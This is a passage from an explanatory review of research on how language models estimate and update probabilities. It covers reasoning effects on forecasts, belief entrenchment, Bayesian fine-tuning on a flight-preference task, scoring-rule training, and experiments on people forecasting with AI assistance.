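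The results were very different for Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained specifically for forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked it open-ended questions, usually with news articles, and inserted an empty reasoning section to make it answer immediately. Its stated confidence was almost the same as when it reasoned. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

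When the model's immediate answer was wrong, the model usually lacked the knowledge it needed, and the right answer was seldom among its other candidates. On the third of questions where the model was least certain, reasoning raised accuracy from 9% to 13%, and the prompt rarely contained the answer.

One difference between the two tests is that GPT-5.5 had to find its own evidence, and more effort helped it search. Training may be another difference. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 judged evidence better with reasoning than without, but that the advantage disappeared after further training on the task. Without that training, Qwen3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all had worse Brier scores than a constant answer of 50%. Telling the models to use a prior of 50%, the true base rate, helped little. Their probabilities became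 somewhat better calibrated but worse at separating true cases from false ones.

Other results suggest that more thinking does not reliably produce better estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), differences between models mattered more than reasoning effort when models estimated quantities and their uncertainty. Across nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, effort had almost no correlation with the size of the errors. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) identifies forecasts on which more capable models did worse, and this pattern was stronger among models that reasoned. The pattern appeared in scores that covered the whole range of possible outcomes, but not in the Brier score for a single threshold.

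Structuring a model's reasoning can help if the model can search for the information the structure requires. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that breaks a forecast into factors and directs GPT-5.4 to search for evidence on each one. On 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the system was more accurate than the same model searching and reasoning freely. Its advantage was largest at low reasoning effort, and at medium and high effort it also needed far fewer searches. Schoenegger and colleagues' Bayesian prompt also imposed a structure, but the models had no way to find the information it called for.

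### Reasoning that reinforces a first opinion

Reasoning can also make a model more confident in whatever it thought at the start. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for this using the martingale property. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should not expect further thought to raise that figure. Across many questions, then, the first probability should not predict the direction of the change. He and colleagues fitted a line:

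change in probability = M × first probability + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. For DeepSeek V3 on forecasting questions, M was 0.034 per step of reasoning. If the model started at 80% on one question and 20% on another, each step would widen the gap by about two points on average.

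He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. The questions were about future events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average, but having two copies of a model debate each other reduced it more.

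Combinations with higher scores also produced less accurate forecasts. At a score near zero, the forecasts were slightly more accurate than always answering 50%, and at 0.04 they were slightly less accurate.

The result from He and colleagues is harder to interpret because GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and gave its own probability after each step, rather than the models stating theirs. If a model argues for one side, GPT-4o's probability may move toward that side even though the model's own probability hasn't changed. But random errors in GPT-4o's first rating would hide some entrenchment, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

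DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, but its score was still positive in all nine chain-of-thought combinations. He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically, and one model is too few to tell whether the reasoning training caused the difference.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists in models with that training. When Eternis-Forecaster 32B's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time, and 72% of the time the model settled on the same wrong answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), whose tests included Qwen3-8B, also found that a full chain of thought often reproduced the initial error. A model may repeat an answer because it lacks the fact needed to correct it, which isn't entrenchment. Repetition becomes a problem when the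 model treats its own argument as extra evidence and raises its confidence.

Reasoning can even introduce a bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities when either a high or a low answer would favour a good cause. In every model tested, the first estimate in the reasoning was less biased than the final answer. For Claude Opus 4.7 at its higher reasoning settings and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final answer was often more biased than even the last estimate in the reasoning.

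Users also can't always detect such influences by reading the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not reflect the change.

### Consistency between conversations

A model can check its answers against each other in the same conversation, but it normally can't see its reasoning from another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reasoned before giving the forecasts that Filbry and colleagues turned into Dutch books. In separate conversations, Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. Gemma's answers to the same questions were 15% and 80%. Sound reasoning in each conversation would not make the two probabilities add up to 100% if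 the model started from a different comparison each time, such as past blockades in one and recent tensions in the other.

More reasoning has not clearly solved the problem. In Potash's tests, the length of a model's reasoning did not predict how coherent its probabilities were. Yamin and colleagues got mixed results for GPT-5. For heart disease, adding GPT-5's diagnosis to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 18% at minimal reasoning and 10% at high reasoning. The stated probability therefore left out less information when the model reasoned more. Averaged over all four conditions, the reductions were 6% and 5%, too close to show a difference.

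Calculating, supplying the inputs and keeping answers consistent are therefore separate jobs. Reasoning helps most with calculating, and code can take over when the calculation is too long. Changing one word can be enough to make a model calculate, as when Li and Rui replaced "indicate" with "compute". The inputs have to come from evidence, and reasoning helps with them mainly by directing a search or turning what the model finds into a number. For consistency, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's probabilities and carrying it from one conversation to the next. They found that models contradict themselves much less when they can see their earlier answers, which supports this recommendation, but a mistaken probability in the record would affect every later conversation.

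## Can training teach a model to update correctly?

Training can make a small model update much more like a Bayesian on the task it is trained on and on similar tasks. In the most extensive experiment, training roughly doubled three models' accuracy at learning a traveller's preferences. The evidence that it teaches a general skill is weaker, because the other tasks also involved working out what someone likes from their choices.

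### Learning a traveller's preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as booking assistants for simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and learns which one the traveller prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each traveller has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the traveller whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers.

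The Bayesian oracle for this task, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 sets of preferences the same probability. Suppose the traveller chooses a $750 nonstop flight over a $100 flight with two stops. Someone who cared only about saving money would have chosen differently, so the program reduces the probability of that set of preferences to zero. It does the same for every other set the choice rules out, divides the probability equally among the rest, and recommends the flight that best suits their average weights. On new sets of flights, it matched the traveller's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

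Random guessing would score 33%. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 37% or 38%, hardly better than after one. GPT-4.1 Mini reached 42%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51% and Llama 3.3 70B 58%. People who played the assistant for 48 of the travellers improved from 39% to 47%. That was better than the small models and worse than the best ones, but all were far below the Bayesian standard.

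Neither chain of thought nor increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 helped Gemma 2 9B much. Even when Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the traveller into the prompt, Gemma's accuracy was still only 38%. Part of its problem was therefore choosing a flight to suit known preferences, which is a separate skill from updating.

### Why a guess can teach more than the answer

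Qiu and colleagues then trained the three small models further on 6,240 example conversations. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong, especially in early rounds. Training on the true answers raised accuracy after five rounds to 61% for Gemma, 62% for Llama and 53% for Qwen. Training on the guesses raised it to 76%, 75% and 68%.

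The likely reason is that the true answer depends on preferences the model can't observe. Suppose the conversation so far makes it 60% probable that the traveller wants flight A, 30% that they want B and 10% that they want C. The best recommendation is A, but A is the true answer in only about six of every ten such conversations, so the model has to average over many of them to learn that A is best. The Bayesian Assistant recommends A every time because its guess depends only on evidence in the conversation. Each example therefore shows the model what that evidence supports.

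With unlimited examples, the two kinds of training should lead to about the same recommendations. Qiu and colleagues added more examples and saw no significant improvement, so noisy answers may not be the whole explanation. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, wrote in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that they had expected the guesses to teach models to maintain uncertainty.

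When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on true answers but replaced 40% of them with random wrong ones, it reached only 45%, so seeing mistakes alone doesn't explain the benefit. The teacher also didn't need the right prior. Gemma reached 66% when trained by a Bayesian Assistant that began with a deliberately unsuitable prior, compared with 61% when trained on true answers.

### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

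Qiu and colleagues tested the flight-trained models on two new tasks. The first replaced flights with hotels, which differed in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. The second used real products with written descriptions, and the shopper might want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's score for hotels and, for shopping, the score of the same model trained on shopping.

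| | Untrained | Trained on true flight choices | Trained on Bayesian flight guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels: Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels: Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels: Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping: Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping: Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping: Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

The hotel task has nearly the same structure as the flight task, so the shopping results are better evidence of transfer. But on the shopping task, Bayesian training had already put Gemma 13 points ahead of the untrained model after the first round, and the lead grew to only 19 points by the fifth. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of training on this task was not statistically significant.

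The researchers also asked 500 people to state their preferences and choose flights. The choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, which made them harder to predict. The untrained models started well, probably because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve over the rounds. The trained models did improve, and those trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses ended up more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that travellers never choose against their own preferences, so one inconsistent choice can permanently reduce the probability of the correct preferences to zero.

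### What changed inside the models

A model could recommend the right flights without representing the traveller's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained. It sets four requirements: the model should act like the Bayesian Assistant, represent the same beliefs, use those beliefs when recommending a flight, and compute its choice from them correctly. The table gives the main results for Gemma in the fifth round.

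| Requirement | Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant's choice (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Representing | KL divergence of decoded beliefs (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Using | Accuracy after belief-swapping (0.5 means no effect) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Computing | Agreement gained by calculating the choice from decoded beliefs | 0.02 | 0.09 |

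The untrained model agreed with the Assistant about as often as chance would predict. When the model trained on Bayesian guesses disagreed with the Assistant, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice, as we would expect from a slightly inaccurate Bayesian.

For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers adjusted the weights to match the probe's output as closely as possible to the Assistant's probabilities, such as the probability that the traveller strongly prefers short flights. Treating every preference as equally probable would have given a divergence from the Assistant's probabilities of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes recovered far less information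 about these probabilities from the untrained model, so the extra information came from the training.

The third requirement needs an experiment because a probe can find information that a model never uses. For each preference, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over the 500 conversations in which the Assistant was most confident of that preference. They then blended this average into the model's numbers during another conversation and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when, and only when, the Assistant's would have. Blending in random numbers instead had almost no effect.

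For the fourth requirement, they applied the Assistant's rule for choosing a flight to the beliefs decoded by the probes. This barely improved on the choices of the model trained on Bayesian guesses, so that model was already choosing about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The other model's choices improved more, which suggests that its internal numbers contained information about the traveller that it didn't fully use.

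The evidence for the last two requirements is only partial:

- Belief-swapping worked well only when it covered many tokens and several layers. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose these settings using the model trained on Bayesian guesses, so the score of 0.52 may understate how much the other model uses its beliefs.
- The probes could still read the beliefs in the upper layers, where swapping them had no effect.
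- The calculation for the fourth requirement took place outside the model. It shows that the model's choices are close to those its decoded beliefs imply, but the model may reach them in another way.

The results also vary between models. Belief-swapping had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Qiu and colleagues had found a similar difference when they asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences and then calculated a recommendation from the ratings. Bayesian training raised the accuracy of these calculated recommendations from 48% to 72% for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama, but only from 34% to 36% for Qwen. Qwen had learned to recommend better flights, but neither test provides much evidence that it did so by forming beliefs about the traveller.

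Even Gemma may not update step by step. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether someone updates after each choice or considers them all at the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some connections between parts of the conversation so that Gemma could use only one of these methods. Its agreement with the Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when it had to combine all the choices at once, and to 0.56 when it had to update one step at a time.

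### Better estimates and better decisions

The flight task scores recommendations, and a model can recommend the right flight even if its probabilities are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained estimates and decisions separately. They used made-up data tables, weather descriptions and clinical notes for which they knew the correct posterior. The model had to estimate a probability and decide whether to act, given the penalties for a false alarm and a miss.

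Suppose the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if the probability of the event is above 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. If the correct posterior is 20%, an estimate of 25% is wrong but harmless, while an estimate of 40% leads to an unnecessary alarm. The expected penalty for that alarm is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for doing nothing. Sun and colleagues call the difference of 1.0 the belief loss. They separate it from any loss or gain that arises when the model's decision doesn't follow from its estimate.

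Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding accurate estimates improved the estimates, but often improved decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely improved the estimates. Splitting the training examples between the two goals improved both. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar.

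A similar gap appeared when Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the traveller's preferences. Recommendations calculated from the preferences it stated were 79% accurate, but the flights it recommended itself were only 55% accurate. Using a program to make the final choice would avoid this problem when the rule for choosing is known.

These results make it hard to accept van Steenkiste and Linzen's broader claim that Bayesian teaching produces agents "capable of cross-domain reasoning". The flight, hotel and shopping tasks all require a model to infer a user's preferences from their choices. Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether training on flights helps a model interpret a medical test or make a forecast, and they trained no model larger than 9 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues found that their training carried over to new costs and to a version with a third option, but they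 trained a separate copy of the model for each subject.

Current models may not need special training for simple problems. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on made no errors that led to losses when the data had at most one feature. With more features, the models did incur losses, mostly because their estimates were wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether Bayesian teaching would improve the estimates of models this capable.

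### Training for coherence

Another approach is to penalise a model when its probabilities conflict. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book against the model as the penalty. Developers could calculate this without knowing the correct answers, so they could generate as many test questions as they liked. Andrews recommends the penalty only alongside other kinds of training, because coherent beliefs can still be wrong.

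Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that ordinary training is enough to cause some incoherence. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. If 80% of the text in one style comes from writers who assert the claim, a perfect predictor of the text gives the claim an 80% probability in that style and 20% in the other. A trader could then make a guaranteed profit by buying a bet on the claim at 20 and selling it at 80. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap, because style is evidence about who is writing in the training text. But how a user phrases a question is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

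Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that looked for profitable bets. This cut the program's profit from questions about a claim and its opposite by about 99%. But in half the training runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers, which are an easy way to be coherent. Adding a calibration term fixed this. In tests at 7 billion parameters, answers that were almost perfectly coherent were also almost completely confident on most items, so some of the apparent coherence of larger models may just be overconfidence.

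### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can also train a model on forecasts and reward it when they turn out to be accurate. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, the model has an incentive to guess when uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains. Many forecasting projects therefore use the Brier score as a penalty. If an event has a true probability of q and the model says p, its expected penalty is:

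q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the model does best by answering p = q. *AlphaBet* applies this reward on every date the model makes a forecast, which rewards it for revising well as news arrives. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses questions whose outcomes aren't yet known, so the answers can't be in the model's training data.

Training on the Brier score can still have side effects. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained on it alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts at open-ended questions. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy. According to Andrews, forecasting training of this kind also reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although consistency wasn't part of the reward.

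Training can also help a larger model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five scoring rules for training gpt-oss-120b, and most of the trained versions beat the original. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and best separated events that happened from those that didn't, while training on a logarithmic score gave the best calibration.

Outcomes are also a noisy training signal, for the same reason that travellers' true choices are. An event with a 70% probability either happens or doesn't, and neither result shows that 70% was right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when the target was the price in a busy prediction market instead of the final outcome. A market price, like the Bayesian Assistant's guess, is an estimate based on the evidence available at the time.

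However, a model can forecast better without updating better. It could improve its Brier score just by learning to make all its forecasts less extreme. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing this kind of training with a separate program that only recalibrates the model's final probabilities, using the same data, model and computing budget for both.

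## Do people forecast better with a model's help, or take over its errors?

People can forecast better with a model's help and still take over its errors. In a November 2023 experiment, people who had GPT-4 Turbo's help made more accurate forecasts than people with a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts, even when the researchers had told GPT-4 Turbo to give biased advice. But when the researchers excluded one unusual question, the biased advice made the group's median forecast worse. Today's models forecast much better, so their advice is more useful, but people who consult the same few models may also make the same mistakes.

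### How good is the advice?

Someone who copies a model's forecasts gains only if the model is the better forecaster. Averaging the model's forecasts with their own can help even if the model is worse, as long as the two make their errors on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. A user gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, for a Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better), and a model gave them 40% and 90%, for a score of 0.185. The averages, 65% and 70%, score 0.106.

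The usual standard for human forecasting is the "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, compares models with them. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. A group's median usually beats most of its members, so by then a typical person would probably have done better by copying a leading model.

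By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

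Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. A system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price, and its score would be weak evidence of how good its advice is on a question that has no market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim that models have matched superforecasters, reporting that they have not done so in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it admits that its sample is small.

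In its tournaments, the forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten human experts, called Pros, with a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus reported that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

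Most people don't use these specialised systems. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also entered ordinary models that received a summary of the news and one standard prompt. The best of them, GPT-5.1, finished outside the top ten, although at least one such bot had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones.

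Alexander also reports that models tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People making decisions usually need conditional forecasts, so scores on ordinary questions may overstate how useful a model's advice is.

### An experiment with good and biased advice

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 1,152 people online and analysed results from the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant. They randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act as a superforecaster, starting from the base rates of similar past events and adjusting for current information. The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident.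 The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. Everyone had to send their assistant at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

The participants forecast six quantities for the end of December 2023, about five weeks ahead. Schoenegger and colleagues took the gap between each forecast and the true figure, limited the effect of extreme values, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also asked the good and biased assistants for their own forecasts.

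| Quantity | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Users' error: control | Users' error: good assistant | Users' error: biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
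| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint site | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| **Mean of all six** | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| **Mean without the hash rate** | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, both GPT-4 Turbo groups were significantly more accurate than the control group, by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the biased one. The difference between those two groups was not significant.

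Forecasts of bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations the network performs per second, had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which is a far smaller number. People in the biased assistant's group were less likely to make this mistake, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher. The good assistant's own forecast was only 49% too low, so most of its users can't have followed it.

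With that question left out, the good assistant's users did significantly better than the biased assistant's users, who still did significantly better than the control group. This result is probably the better guide to the value of the advice, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

The benefit is harder to interpret because nobody forecast without an assistant. The control group used a weak chatbot that wouldn't forecast, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 Turbo was better than that chatbot, but not that it was better than no help. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that people would have done better alone, but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

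Better forecasters gained about as much as worse ones, but the researchers judged each person's skill from only three short questions.

### Why did biased advice help?

One likely reason is that the biased assistant still gave people a number of roughly the right size. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and some guesses were wildly wrong. An answer 46% too high would be a bad forecast for a professional, but the experiment measured errors relative to the spread in the control group. By that measure, the biased assistant's users were almost perfect on the flights question, with an average error of 0.03. The usual size of a quantity is a base rate, so the assistant may have helped people mainly by supplying base rates, even though it was instructed to neglect them.

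The scoring also didn't measure part of the assistant's bias. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, but participants entered only a single number, so they could adopt the assistant's overconfidence without lowering their accuracy scores.

Another explanation, suggested by Schoenegger and colleagues, is that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think more carefully. Their design can't test this because the control assistant was less capable and also gave no forecasts. A better control would have been a capable model that discussed the question without giving its own estimate.

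People also did not simply copy the assistants. On the Dow Jones and flights questions, the biased assistant's users were more accurate than the good assistant's users, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse. But the bad advice probably did affect some users' forecasts. The biased assistant was least accurate on the migrants question, where its users were hardly more accurate than the control group, while the good assistant's users halved their error. On the rouble question, the biased assistant's users had a larger average error than the control group.

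Schoenegger and colleagues did not measure whether the assistants changed people's own base-rate neglect. They told one assistant to neglect base rates, but they did not give participants a base rate and a piece of evidence and check how they combined the two. We can't infer base-rate neglect from a bad forecast of the exchange rate, because people can forecast it badly for many other reasons.

Researchers could test this question directly by giving people Kahneman and Tversky's engineer and lawyer problem to solve alone, with a good assistant, or with one that gives base rates too little weight. If people took over the biased assistant's error, changing the base rate would move their answers less than the answers of people working alone. Answers given with the good assistant would move more if it corrected people's errors.

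### Copying, checking and reasoning

Whether advice helps or harms may also depend on how people use it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study of 78 students and other adults in teams of three. Each team received ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro. Team members discussed the questions but entered their own forecasts.

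Ming then sorted the AI users into three groups by how they worked with the model. "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The table shows each group's Brier score multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
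| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Checked an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who used the model to check a guess did much worse than people without AI, and would have done better by answering 50% every time. They may have looked for support and become too confident when they got it, especially since models tend to agree with views their users have stated. Ming noted that they used the model to reinforce their own reasoning rather than challenge it, which fits this explanation.

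The nine people who reasoned with the model scored better than any of the four models alone. In Ming's account, they explored what might make a forecast wrong while the model supplied the data. Their score of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, although the paper says that they "matched or exceeded" the market. The markets were open at the time, so anyone who copied the price could have scored about as well.

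Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working, so we can't conclude that checking a guess makes people worse or that reasoning with a model makes them better. The nine who reasoned with the model differed from the other AI users in ways that could matter, such as scoring higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility. Among people who worked without AI, those who scored higher on either trait also tended to be more accurate. The safest comparison is between everyone who had a model and everyone who didn't. The average for people with a model, weighting their three groups by size, is 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 for people without one.

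The data also have some oddities. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which must be a data error because an average of squares can't be negative. The scores of people without AI had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. We would expect much more variation, since on ten questions a single forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen adds 8 points to a person's score. It is also unclear why people who mostly adopted the models' answers scored 10.4 when the models scored 5.5. Ming describes the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger study. It will fix when people make their forecasts relative to the market and, where possible, assign them to a way of working.

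A side experiment suggests that much of the benefit for people who copied came from the model's answers. Another 30 people used a small model that Ming had adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have copied scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. A larger share of the 30 reasoned with the model, 30% instead of 21%, but users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10.

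### Errors that don't cancel

Advice can make individuals more accurate on average while making their group's median forecast less accurate. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, excluding the hash rate question, the biased assistant reduced the average individual's error from 0.67 to 0.47. But the error of the median forecast was 0.28 for the biased assistant's users, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the good assistant's users.

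This can happen because the median of a group's guesses can be close to the truth when some are far too low and others far too high, even if few individual guesses are close. Advice that is 50% too high may bring everyone into a sensible range, but it also moves them all to the same side of the true figure. The biased assistant's group had the best median when the hash rate question was included, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about groups.

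The damage from shared errors depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose k forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors that correlate at ρ. Averaging their forecasts then reduces random error as much as averaging this number of independent forecasts:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters are worth 3.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, they are worth only 1.3.

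In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. The prompt gave some background but told the models not to explain their reasoning. The models' errors (the forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

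That conclusion goes too far. The calculation subtracts the same outcome from both models' forecasts, which makes their errors correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. The same would happen with two people who know nothing about the questions and independently write down random probabilities. If half the events happen and each person's answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

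This is a serious problem because the models' forecasts were often inaccurate. Spiro suspected that the models' training data contained some of the outcomes, so he repeated the analysis without the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. On the remaining 414 questions, their Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.25, close to the score for always answering 50%, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.10. Forecasters with so little information would have highly correlated errors even if they shared no mistaken beliefs. Comparing each model's forecast with the crowd's instead of with the outcome would be a better way to find shared mistakes.

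Spiro has some more direct evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging forecasts from different models would not remove an error like this, because they all err in the same direction.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' forecasts with each other, so the outcomes could not inflate the similarity. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting differed more.

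Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best team of five forecasts, allowing up to three from the same model. The winning team had two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They scored teams on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing Grok 4 with the best alternative lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely substitute for the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, so its value to the team came mainly from how its forecasts differed from the others'.

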